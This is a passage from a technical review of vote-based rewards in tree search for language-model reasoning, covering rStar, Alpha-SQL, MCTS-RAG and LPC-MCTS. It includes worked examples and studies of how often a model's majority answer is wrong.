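| Vote among 64 samples | 58.51 | 63.61 | 63.46 | 67.39 | 62.74 |
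| Vote among 128 samples | 58.37 | 62.01 | 63.31 | 66.67 | 59.53 |
| rStar's tree, majority answer | 61.57 | 69.43 | 65.50 | 71.47 | 65.50 |

This is what the jury arithmetic predicts if there are many questions on which the model leans slightly toward the wrong answer.

The majority answer in rStar's tree did better than any of the plain votes. The tree includes restatements of the question and different ways of breaking it up, whereas a plain vote samples repeatedly from one prompt. For some questions, this difference may have changed which answer was most common.

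As for the reward itself, Qi and colleagues compared their generator with a version that scores each action by self-evaluation. The vote-based reward did better in all eight comparisons:

| Accuracy (%) | Final choice | Self-evaluation | Vote-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, GSM8K | majority | 70.28 | 74.38 |
| LLaMA3-8B, GSM8K | checker | 82.18 | 85.52 |
| LLaMA3-8B, StrategyQA | majority | 65.07 | 65.50 |
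| LLaMA3-8B, StrategyQA | checker | 66.22 | 67.69 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | majority | 88.07 | 88.70 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | checker | 89.92 | 91.13 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, StrategyQA | majority | 69.28 | 71.47 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, StrategyQA | checker | 69.43 | 71.57 |

This is good evidence that vote share guides small models better than their own ratings of each step. It is harder to tell how much vote share helps in absolute terms, because Qi and colleagues tested RAP with random rewards but report no such test of rStar. With random rewards, a tree with five kinds of action might have scored nearly as well, or much worse. They also report no run with rewards from an answer key, which would show how much accuracy the search loses when the vote is wrong.

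### Alpha-SQL: votes on query results

In math, two paths agree if they end in the same number. Agreement is harder to define when the answer is a program, because programs written differently can do the same thing. *Alpha-SQL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates ordinary questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It checks for agreement by running the programs and comparing their results.

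The root of the tree holds the question and the database schema, a description of the tables and their columns. The model can take seven actions: rephrase the question (an action borrowed from rStar), select the relevant columns, identify the values to filter by, identify the functions it needs, write the query, revise the query, or finish. Each action can appear only once on a path, which still leaves more than 3,000 possible paths per question. The search runs 24 rollouts.

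At a new node, the model tries each permitted action three times, and Alpha-SQL merges identical results. If all three attempts select the same columns, the tree gets one new child instead of three. Repeating a step therefore doesn't give it extra branches, so how often the model produces a result affects the search mainly through the reward.

When a path ends in a query $y$ for question $q$ and database $D$, Alpha-SQL goes back to the action that wrote $y$, either the writing step or the revision step, and samples $N = 5$ new queries $y_1, \dots, y_5$ from there. The reward is the fraction of them that return the same result as $y$:

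$$R(y, q, D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{Execute}(y, D) = \mathrm{Execute}(y_i, D)\big].$$

As in rStar, the search adds this reward to every node on the path.

One example question in Alpha-SQL's prompts is how many Thai restaurants there are on San Pablo Avenue in Albany. Suppose the path's query returns 3, and so do four of the five new queries, though some list their conditions in a different order. The fifth omits the city and returns 7, so the reward is 4/5, or 0.8.

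With only five samples, this is a rough estimate. If each new query has a 60% chance of matching, the reward averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a single reward of 0.4 or 0.8 would be common. Repeated visits average out this noise, but they don't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Running the queries catches some mistakes. A query that refers to a nonexistent column produces an error, and Alpha-SQL filters out invalid queries before it compares results. The revision action also shows the model the error message or a suspicious result, such as an empty table, and lets it try again for up to ten rounds. Like the environment in LATS, the database supplies information that doesn't come from the model.

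But a valid query can still answer the wrong question. If the model ignores the street and counts all the Thai restaurants in Albany, the database will still return a number, and if the five new queries ignore the street too, the reward is 1. Matching results also don't guarantee that two queries mean the same thing. If every Thai restaurant in Albany happens to be on San Pablo Avenue, queries with and without the street will return the same count until a Thai restaurant opens on another street.

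Alpha-SQL's five new queries are more likely to share mistakes because they all start from the same earlier steps. If the path has already selected the wrong columns or the wrong filter value, the new queries will usually repeat the mistake. Such mistakes are common. Li and colleagues cite one earlier analysis that traced 20% of errors on BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, to the wrong filter columns or values, and another that traced 19% to functions. Alpha-SQL has separate actions for both, which may prevent some of these errors, but the reward is unlikely to reveal the ones that remain.

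Alpha-SQL makes its final choice by a tree-wide vote, running the queries from all the finished paths and returning one whose result agrees most with the others. Li and colleagues justify this by arguing that different reasoning paths to the same question should converge on equivalent queries. The vote can catch a wrong column choice confined to one branch. But branches with high same-prefix rewards receive more visits and so tend to contribute more finished paths, which gives them more votes. The final vote therefore partly counts the earlier agreement a second time.

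### What Alpha-SQL's results show

Alpha-SQL reached 69.7% on the 1,534-question BIRD development set with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The best earlier method without task-specific training had scored 67.2% with GPT-4o, while two systems with such training had reached 73.0% and 73.3%. Even with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, Alpha-SQL scored 66.8%.

On a subset of 147 questions, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 47.6% with a direct prompt to 64.6% with Alpha-SQL, a gain of 25 questions. This is a large improvement over a single direct answer, but Li and colleagues don't compare the tree with a plain vote among many SQL queries from the same model. That comparison made rStar's tree look less important.

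Alpha-SQL does report how often a correct query appeared anywhere among the candidates, which it calls upper-bound accuracy and which corresponds to coverage. Subtracting the final accuracy from this gives the share of questions where a correct query was available but the vote selected a wrong one. Both accuracies rose with the number of rollouts. The paper plots the two curves but gives no figures for the gap, so it's hard to say how much a better selection method would improve accuracy.

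The ablations (tests that remove one part of a system at a time) cover the actions but not the reward. All of them used the 147-question subset:

| Action removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Revising the query | −1.8 |
| Selecting columns | −1.5 |
| Rephrasing the question | −0.7 |
| Identifying functions | −0.6 |
| Identifying filter values | −0.4 |

One question is worth about 0.7 points here, so even the largest drop amounts to fewer than three questions. That drop is for the action that uses feedback from the database, which may not be a coincidence, but the numbers are too small to tell. They also don't show whether the vote-based reward helped. The gain might come from the actions, the revisions and the final vote, with the search doing little more than producing varied candidates.

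### Later systems

Some related systems kept the vote but changed how its result moves through the tree. HiAR-ICL, which Wei and colleagues describe in their 2025 survey, can score a finished path by majority vote or with a trained reward model. With either one, it updates a node by

$$Q \leftarrow \alpha Q + (1-\alpha)\, r,$$

so that the latest reward counts for a fixed share of the new value. Suppose a node has averaged 0.8 over four visits and the next path earns 0.2. In rStar, its average falls to 0.68. In HiAR-ICL with $\alpha = 0.5$, it falls to 0.5. This lets the search react faster when a promising branch starts to go wrong, but it also gives one unlucky vote much more influence.

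MCTS-RAG, a direct descendant of rStar, lets the model look things up while it reasons. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MCTS-RAG*, took three of their actions from rStar and added others that search for documents and summarize them. There is no second model to check the paths. Instead, the system groups the candidate answers by meaning and gives each answer $a$ the score

$$\mathrm{Score}(a) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C(a)} \mathrm{Reward}(c)}{\sum_{c \in C} \mathrm{Reward}(c)},$$

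where $C$ is the set of all finished paths and $C(a)$ contains those that end in $a$. A path's reward is the product of the rewards of its nodes.

This is a tree-wide vote weighted by each path's reward. One path with a reward of 0.9 beats three paths that share another answer and have rewards of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. A correct minority can therefore win if the rewards favor it, but the paper doesn't define how a node gets its reward. Multiplying the node rewards also penalizes long solutions. With a reward of 0.8 at every node, a two-node path scores 0.64 and a four-node path scores 0.41.

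On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.64% with MCTS-RAG and 32.32% with rStar. The weighted vote is unlikely to explain the difference, because MCTS-RAG also scored 32.32% when Hu and colleagues disabled its retrieval actions.

Retrieval can correct a wrong consensus if the model lacked a fact, but it can also create a wrong consensus. Hu and colleagues found that early retrieval errors could grow as the search continued, until wrong information dominated the later reasoning, which they call amplification error. They also describe a model that was asked who was US president when the first person landed on the Moon. The search returned documents about John F. Kennedy's 1962 speech and Richard Nixon's 1969 phone call to the astronauts, and the model answered Kennedy. Any path that continues from this step has the same documents and the same faulty summary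 in its prompt, so a vote among these paths would probably favor Kennedy too.

The rStar line later moved toward trained evaluators. *rStar-Math* (2025) uses a process preference model, which learns to score individual reasoning steps. Over four rounds, the system improved both this evaluator and the model that writes the solutions, using millions of generated solutions to 747,000 math problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8% to 90.0%. Because the solution-writing model also improved, we can't tell from this gain how much the better evaluator contributed.

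## A worked example: what the search does when the common answer is wrong

The bee problem can show how vote-based rewards behave when most paths agree on a wrong answer. The correct answer is 75. The common wrong answer, W, is 90, which comes from forgetting the 15 bees that returned. Suppose the search tree has two branches. Branch A first works out how many bees are outside after the first return, while branch B first adds up all the bees that left. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

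| Share of paths that end in | Correct answer | W | Each of ten other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| Branch B | 10% | 70% | 2% |
| Whole tree, with equal visits | 35% | 45% | 2% |

With an answer key, the average reward would be 0.60 in A and 0.10 in B, so the search would favor A. Without a key, the search has to use some kind of vote.

### Four rewards based on votes

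Let $p(a)$ be the probability that a path through a branch ends in answer $a$, $t(a)$ the share of all finished paths in the tree that end in $a$, and $m$ the tree-wide majority answer. For simplicity, all paths in a branch share the same opening step, and each branch has enough paths for vote shares to match the probabilities.

| Rule | What a path earns | Expected reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
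| Top share | Vote share of its branch's most common answer | $\max_a p(a)$ | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Fresh samples | Share of new samples from its branch that match its answer | $\sum_a p(a)^2$ | 0.404 | 0.504 |
| Tree-wide share | Share of all finished paths that match its answer | $\sum_a p(a)\,t(a)$ | 0.304 | 0.354 |
| Majority match | 1 if it matches the tree-wide majority answer, otherwise 0 | $p(m)$ | 0.20 | 0.70 |

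Under the fresh-samples rule, a path through A has a 0.60 chance of ending in the correct answer, and it then matches 60% of the new samples. Adding up the other answers in the same way gives

$$0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 10 \times 0.02^2 = 0.404.$$

For the tree-wide share, the second factor in each product comes from the whole tree:

$$0.6 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.45 + 10 \times 0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.304.$$

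Alpha-SQL applies the fresh-samples rule to query results instead of answers. rStar's reward is also a vote share, but its paper doesn't specify which samples are counted.

All four rules give B the higher reward, even though a path through A is six times as likely to be correct. This happens because B's errors are concentrated on one answer. If B's wrong paths, which make up 90% of its total, were spread evenly over eleven answers, each answer would get about 8%, B's top share would fall to 10%, and all four rules would favor A. Concentrated errors are a realistic assumption. On open-ended questions, Althoubi found that turning on a model's reasoning mode cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the previous count.

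The fresh-samples rule does favor correct paths inside branch A, where a correct path earns 0.60 on average and a path to W earns 0.20. Inside B, a correct path earns 0.10 on average and a path to W earns 0.70. So if the search goes deeper into B, the reward will also steer it away from the few correct paths there.

### Why more search doesn't help

Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT in their 2006 paper *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They showed that the number of visits to a weaker branch grows only with the logarithm of total visits. The chance of choosing the best branch therefore tends to 1, where "best" means having the highest average reward. In this tree, that branch is B.

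The table below shows how UCT would divide its visits if the exploration weight were $w = 1$ and average rewards equaled their expected values. The split is the same under the top-share and fresh-samples rules because both put B ahead by 0.10.

| Total visits | Visits to B | Paths ending in the correct answer | Paths ending in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 19% | 61% |
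| 10,000 | 95% | 13% | 67% |

At rStar's budget of 32 rollouts, the harm is fairly mild because the exploration bonus offsets most of the difference in reward. Under the majority-match rule, where that difference is 0.50, about 85% of the visits would go to B if W led throughout.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the accuracy of plain voting levels off at a limit set by the model's answer probabilities. In tree search, the reward also changes the mix of answers, and in this example it raises W's share from 45% toward 70%.

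The guarantee is less secure in deeper trees. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the 2006 proof relies on an independence condition that doesn't hold there, because the rewards reaching a node depend on earlier choices further down. They proved convergence for a different bonus, which grows with the fourth root of the parent's visit count instead of the square root of the count's logarithm. rStar and Alpha-SQL use the logarithmic version. Switching bonuses wouldn't help with a wrong consensus, since the other bonus also leads the search to the highest reward.

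### When visits change the vote

Under the tree-wide share rule, the reward depends on how the search has divided its visits so far. If B receives 70% of the visits, the correct answer's share of the tree falls to 25% and W's rises to 55%. The expected rewards become 0.264 for A and 0.414 for B, so B's lead triples from 0.05 to 0.15. The search then visits B even more often, which raises W's share again.

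The loop can also run the other way. In this tree, B's expected reward minus A's is

$$0.5 \times \big(t(\text{W}) - t(\text{correct})\big),$$

so B is ahead only while W leads the tree-wide vote, which requires B to have more than 40% of the visits. With 30% of the visits on B, the rewards are 0.344 for A and 0.294 for B, and the search moves toward the correct answer. The majority-match rule has the same tipping point, but the change is abrupt. As soon as the correct answer takes the lead, the expected rewards switch from 0.20 and 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.10.

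Early luck can therefore decide the outcome. After one path from each branch, the correct answer is ahead of W with probability 0.20, W is ahead with probability 0.32, and otherwise they are tied. A larger exploration bonus, the usual protection against early bad luck, would not help here because it would keep the visits nearly equal, and W leads when visits are equal.

Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis assumes that each branch's expected average reward settles at some limit. Under the tree-wide rules, that limit depends on which branch the search visits more, so the analysis doesn't determine which branch wins here.

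The top-share and fresh-samples rules have no such loop, because their votes stay within one branch and don't depend on how often the search visits the other. In a deeper tree, a branch's average can still shift as the search favors some of its sub-branches, but a given path's expected reward stays the same. In this example, that stability is a disadvantage, because the same-prefix rules will always favor B in the long run, while a lucky start can lead the tree-wide rules toward the correct answer.

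### A wrong majority that the search can overturn

Same-prefix votes do much better if the correct branch is the more consistent one. Suppose that A now gives the correct answer 80% of the time, W 10%, and the ten other answers 1% each. B gives the correct answer 10% of the time, W 60%, and the others 3% each. The model begins with B's opening step in 70% of its samples, so a plain vote returns W, with 45% of the votes to the correct answer's 31%.

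| Expected reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Top share | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Fresh samples | 0.651 | 0.379 |
| Tree-wide share, 70% of visits on B | 0.295 | 0.308 |
| Tree-wide share, equal visits | 0.397 | 0.261 |
| Majority match, 70% of visits on B | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Majority match, equal visits | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The top-share and fresh-samples rules favor A no matter how rarely the model starts there. As visits shift to A, the correct answer becomes more common in the tree. Once B has less than about 58% of the visits, the correct answer leads the tree-wide vote, so even a system that makes its final choice by that vote would return it.

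The tree-wide rules also favor A if both branches get equal visits early on, since the correct answer then leads by 45% to 35%. The visits can be equal because the search chooses between branches by their scores, regardless of how often the model would have started each one. Plain voting can't make that correction, which may be part of why the majority answer in rStar's tree was correct more often than a plain vote among 128 samples.

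### When each rule ranks the branches correctly

If A is the more accurate branch, each rule ranks it above B under a different condition:

| Rule | A gets the higher reward when |
|---|---|
| Top share | $\max_a p_A(a) > \max_a p_B(a)$ |
| Fresh samples | $\sum_a p_A(a)^2 > \sum_a p_B(a)^2$ |
| Tree-wide share | $\sum_a \big(p_A(a) - p_B(a)\big)\,t(a) > 0$ |
| Majority match | $p_A(m) > p_B(m)$ |

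If the correct answer is the most common one in both branches, each branch's top share equals its accuracy and the ranking is right. If B's most common answer is wrong, the ranking is right only if the correct answer is more common in A than the wrong answer is in B. That condition failed in the first tree (60% in A, 70% in B) and held in the second (80% in A, 60% in B).

Yes-or-no questions are especially risky for the same-prefix rules. A branch that is right 70% of the time has a top share of 0.70, but one that is right 20% of the time has a top share of 0.80, because it gives the same wrong answer the other 80% of the time. The fresh-samples rule also gives the less accurate branch a higher reward, 0.68 compared with 0.58.

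The majority-match rule always ranks the branches correctly if the tree-wide majority is correct, because it then gives the same expected reward as an answer key would. If the majority is wrong, the rule ranks A higher only if A also produces that wrong answer more often than B.

The search can estimate both sides of every inequality in the table from its own samples, but it cannot determine whether the branch with the higher reward is more accurate.

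### Paraphrases as separate branches

Equal visits help in the second tree only if each approach has one branch. Suppose instead that the model writes three versions of A's opening step and seven of B's, each worded slightly differently. If the search visits all ten branches equally, B's approach gets 70% of the visits, and W leads again. Alpha-SQL avoids some of this duplication by merging steps with identical results, but in ordinary prose two versions of the same step rarely match exactly.

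Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) named this problem "count fragmentation" in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*. In one of their trees, a branch that solved a problem by substitution already had eight visits, and two other branches had one visit each. One of those two repeated the substitution in different words and the other tried a new method, but UCT gave both the same exploration bonus.

To measure the cost, Zhang and colleagues used regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best branch. Suppose that strategy $c$ appears in $m_c$ wordings and that its average reward is $\Delta_c$ below the best strategy's. After $T$ visits, the expected regret with separate counts is approximately

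$$2 \ln T \sum_c \frac{m_c}{\Delta_c},$$

where the sum runs over the inferior strategies. If all wordings of a strategy share one count, each $m_c$ becomes 1. So if every inferior strategy has three wordings, separate counts lead to about three times as much regret in the long run. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for whole trees with fixed rewards at the leaves. Both proofs assume that the best strategy has only one wording. If it had several, some of the repeated visits would go to the best strategy and wouldn't be wasted.

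In practice, the search has no labels showing which branches are paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues' method, LPC-MCTS (Learned Pseudo-Count MCTS), uses the model's internal representation of the text to estimate how familiar a piece of reasoning is. Each time a representation occurs, the method pairs it with 20 new random signs, each +1 or −1, and trains a small add-on to the model to predict them. Since the signs are random, the best prediction for each after $n$ occurrences is the average of the $n$ signs seen so far, and the expected square of that average is $1/n$. Inverting the squared prediction therefore gives an estimated count. Similar representations get similar predictions, so a reworded step can get part of the original's count.

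The counts transfer between paraphrases, but only weakly. After 16 training updates on one branch, the estimated counts rose by 5.5% for sibling branches with the same reasoning pattern and fell by 3.2% for siblings with a different pattern. If paraphrases fully shared a count, it would have risen by the same amount for every wording.

In training, LPC-MCTS used answer keys to give each path +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It had no answer keys at test time, so after each finished path, the search gave +1 to every path that matched the current tree-wide majority and −1 to the rest, then recalculated the values throughout the tree. This is the majority-match rule with −1 instead of 0 for paths that don't match. The change doubles the difference between the branches, which has the same effect on UCT as halving the exploration weight.

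Zhang and colleagues tested this on five sets of competition math problems. For each problem, they measured the share of 16 finished paths that were correct, which shows whether the search moves toward correct answers rather than whether a final vote picks one.

| Average share of correct paths (%) | Direct sampling | Search with ordinary counts | Search with learned counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before reinforcement learning | 10.00 | 12.42 | not tested |
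| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with LPC-MCTS | 24.25 | 29.00 | 32.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, before reinforcement learning | 30.46 | 27.38 | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with LPC-MCTS | 54.00 | 63.79 | 66.50 |

With the trained model held fixed, learned counts added 3.79 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.71 for Qwen3-4B. They also reduced generated tokens by 42% and 22%, although the running time stayed about the same. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the gains were only about half a point. The trees there had fewer real alternatives and averaged 1.8 effective branches at the first level, compared with 4.1 in math.

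This is good evidence that the learned counts help, but the regret theorem may not explain why. The theorem applies to counts that rise with every visit, but the add-on is frozen at test time, so revisiting a branch doesn't raise its count. The bonus acts more like a fixed preference for reasoning that was unusual during training.

The results for Qwen3-4B fit the worked example. Search with majority-based rewards lowered its share of correct paths before reinforcement learning, when the majority was probably wrong more often, and raised it by almost 10 points afterward. But Qwen2.5-7B gained from search even when only 10% of its direct samples were correct. Qwen3-4B's drop could also have another cause, since some trees may have reached their search limit before finishing 16 paths, and each missing path counted as wrong.

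Learned counts change the exploration bonus but not the reward, so they don't correct a wrong majority and could even make it harder for the search to recover from one. In the first tree, A contains most of the correct paths, but B has the higher vote-based reward, so the theorem treats every visit to A as regret. If A's approach had three wordings and B's had one, separate counts under the fresh-samples rule would eventually give A about three times as many visits as a shared count would.

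## How often the majority is wrong: tests on science questions and on reasoning modes

In the worked example, the most common answer was wrong by assumption. In tests on graduate-level science questions, the most common answer was wrong about two thirds of the time for two small models. On law school admission questions, it was wrong only 1% to 2% of the time for two leading models from 2025.

### Voting on hard science questions

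Utkarsh Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, from August 2026, covers all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice part of the GPQA science benchmark. Bahuguna sampled 64 reasoning paths per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then drew smaller groups from these paths to find the expected accuracy of votes of 1 to 64 paths. As before, voting backfires on a question if a 64-path vote has lower expected accuracy than a single path.

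| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Overall accuracy, one path | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Overall accuracy, 64-path vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Majority voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time on each of three questions and 60% of the time on a fourth. With enough votes, accuracy falls to 0% on the first three and rises to 100% on the fourth. Voting then lowers accuracy on 75% of the questions, but average accuracy rises from 22.5% to 25%.

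Backfire therefore counts any loss of accuracy, however small, and many of the losses are on questions the model would probably have got wrong anyway. For a vote-based reward, the backfire rate matters mainly because it indicates how often the model's most common answer is wrong. It slightly understates this, because accuracy can't fall on questions the model never answers correctly. The 64-path vote was wrong on about 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama.

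The result is solid for these two models. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 questions and, before analyzing the other 151, publicly predicted that voting would backfire on at least a third of them. The rates for the two models were 60.3% and 65.6%. Qwen's result is more informative because Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Voting with Qwen backfired on 67% of chemistry questions, 50% of physics questions and 37% of the 19 biology questions.

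### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Accuracy can also peak at a moderate number of votes. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024), Chen, Davis and colleagues found this with GPT-3.5 on several benchmarks, including high school physics questions. They attributed it to the mix of easy questions, where more votes help, and hard ones, where more votes hurt.

Suppose that a test has two-option questions, half of them easy (the model is right 80% of the time) and half hard (40%).

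| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 61.7% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 51.0% |

The easy questions gain quickly and then have little left to gain, while the hard ones keep losing slowly. If each sample is right with probability $p$, going from $2m-1$ votes to $2m+1$ changes the accuracy by

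$$(2p-1)\binom{2m-1}{m}\big[p(1-p)\big]^m.$$

The change is a gain when $p$ is above one half and a loss when it is below. It shrinks to zero faster the further $p$ is from one half, so the losses at 40% last longer than the gains at 80%.

In this example, accuracy rises at first only if more than a third of the questions are easy. The theorem in Chen and colleagues' paper has the same boundary, but its inequality is reversed. As printed, the theorem predicts a steady rise here, although accuracy ends up near 50%.

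All five models declined on StrategyQA in the rStar experiments, which fits this explanation. The GPQA Diamond questions also varied widely in difficulty, but the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Qwen's accuracy on Bahuguna's 151 test questions was 31.8% with either one path or 64.

### Stronger models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and its smaller versions. Fifty-three graduate students wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

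On GPQA, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini but not more accurate. Its majority answer had a vote share of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For GPT-4.1-mini, the majority answer reached that share in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

The 48% figure may not apply to votes among reasoning paths, because the students didn't ask GPT-4.1 to reason step by step. When they asked GPT-4.1-mini to do so, its error rate at high agreement fell from 39% to 28%. Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions.

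Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus's majority answer was right on only 58% of all 48 questions. Althoubi measured 62.9% on the full GPQA set for Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, with its reasoning mode on. Opus may therefore have scored lower because Ding's test asked for a direct answer.

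Wrong majorities are much rarer on questions that strong models find easy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), several models answered 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test five times each. Voting raised scores by less than two points, which the paper describes as too small to matter in practice, but the models had few errors to correct. Claude Opus 4 got about 30 questions wrong on its first attempt. Voting corrected 13 of them and made 4 correct answers wrong, leaving 2.0% of the questions wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25 wrong, and voting corrected 14 and made 3 correct answers wrong, leaving 1.4% wrong. On missed questions, the models typically gave the same wrong answer all five times.

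Bahuguna describes a similar pattern in a study of financial questions by a different Zhang and colleagues (2026). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60% of their errors had at least 80% agreement across reworded versions of the question. So a stronger model can have far fewer wrong majorities overall, but voting still can't fix most of its remaining errors.

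Voting can also lower the accuracy of a strong model. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), the majority of three Gemini runs scored 77.38, compared with 78.54 for a single ordinary call. Two or more runs often made the same mistake, such as counting one person twice across two shots.

### Why wrong answers agree

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to study how wrong majorities form. They looked only at runs (sets of 50 samples from one student's prompt) in which the majority answer was wrong. Their agreement index is

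$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{average vote share of the majority answer in wrong runs}}{(1-p)/(C-1)},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of a single sample and $C$ is the number of possible answers. The denominator is the share each wrong answer would get if errors spread evenly. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, $p = 0.474$ and $C = 4$, so the denominator is 0.175. The index was 4.94, which means that the winning wrong answer had an average vote share of about 0.87.

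They then simulated votes under three sets of assumptions, each allowing more structure than the last, and measured how much of the observed agreement each simulation reproduced. Every simulation kept the model's actual accuracy on each question.

| What the simulation assumes about wrong votes | Agreement reproduced, GPQA | Agreement reproduced, AIME |
|---|---|---|
| They spread evenly over the wrong answers | 43–55% | 34–44% |
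| Each question has its own popular wrong answers | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| The popular wrong answers also vary between runs | 85–101% | 138–210% |

Assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly leaves about half or more of the agreement unexplained. Accounting for popular wrong answers, which the researchers estimated from other runs of the same question, leaves only 7% to 19% unexplained on GPQA but 22% to 41% on AIME. Variation between runs could account for the rest on AIME, but the simulation of this variation produces far more agreement than the models did, so it doesn't establish how much of the rest the variation caused.

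Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, using one sampling procedure for all five. In these models, popular wrong answers reproduced 100% to 106% of the agreement on both benchmarks. They present this as a contrast between GPT-4.1 and the open-weight models, but acknowledge that the sampling procedures also differed.

The prompts are a simpler explanation. When the prompt and the weights are fixed, samples are independent, so each question's answer probabilities should account for all the agreement. The students in Ding's data used different prompts, and each prompt may have made a different wrong answer more likely.

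They also found that when different students ran GPT-4.1-mini on the same GPQA question, the majority answer changed 40% of the time. It still changed 17% of the time when one of the runs had at least 98% agreement. Some wrong majorities may therefore depend on how the question is worded, in which case rewording it could change the majority answer.

Even when all 50 GPT-4.1 samples gave the same answer to a GPQA question, that answer was correct only 59% of the time.

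### Turning reasoning on and off

Althoubi's September 2026 study compares Qwen3 with and without a long reasoning chain, using the same weights for both modes. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one usually means comparing different weights and training data as well. The study tested two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, plus four other models. Each of these eight setups answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

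To measure how concentrated the errors were, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose five sampled answers to the bee problem are wrong, four of them 90 and one 45. The probability that two of these answers, picked at random, are the same is $(4 \times 3)/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$. If all five wrong answers differed, it would be zero.

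| Probability that two wrong answers match | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition math) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

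The probability rose in all ten comparisons. Several of the differences are uncertain, so the evidence is mainly that they all go in the same direction. The rise could occur because reasoning leaves errors on fewer and harder questions, where wrong answers might match more often anyway. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes had made at least two errors. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

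This should make voting less useful, but the overall loss was small because reasoning also made wrong majorities rarer. If most samples are correct, the vote is correct however the errors are distributed. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions with at most three correct samples out of eight fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On GPQA Diamond it fell less, from 47.0% to 33.9% for the 8B model and from 38.8% to 27.3% for the 32B model.

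On MATH-500, voting raised the 8B model's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. Voting removed a little under a third of the errors in both modes, although the gain in percentage points was much smaller with reasoning on. A single path with reasoning on was also more accurate than a vote among eight paths with reasoning off, and used fewer tokens (about 5,300 compared with 9,600).

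Reasoning may still make a wrong majority harder to overturn. When only one to three of the eight samples were correct, the correct answer won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. There were too few such questions to be confident in this difference. In tree search, a wrong branch gets a higher reward when more samples agree on the same wrong answer, so turning on reasoning could make misleading rewards less common but larger.

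### Confidence signals that don't identify a wrong majority

A system that could detect when the majority was wrong could stop voting early or ignore the vote. Bahuguna calculated that choosing the best number of votes for each GPQA question would have raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%, but this calculation used the answer key. He estimated that the achievable gain over a single path was closer to 10 to 12 points, though none of the signals he examined offered a way to achieve it.

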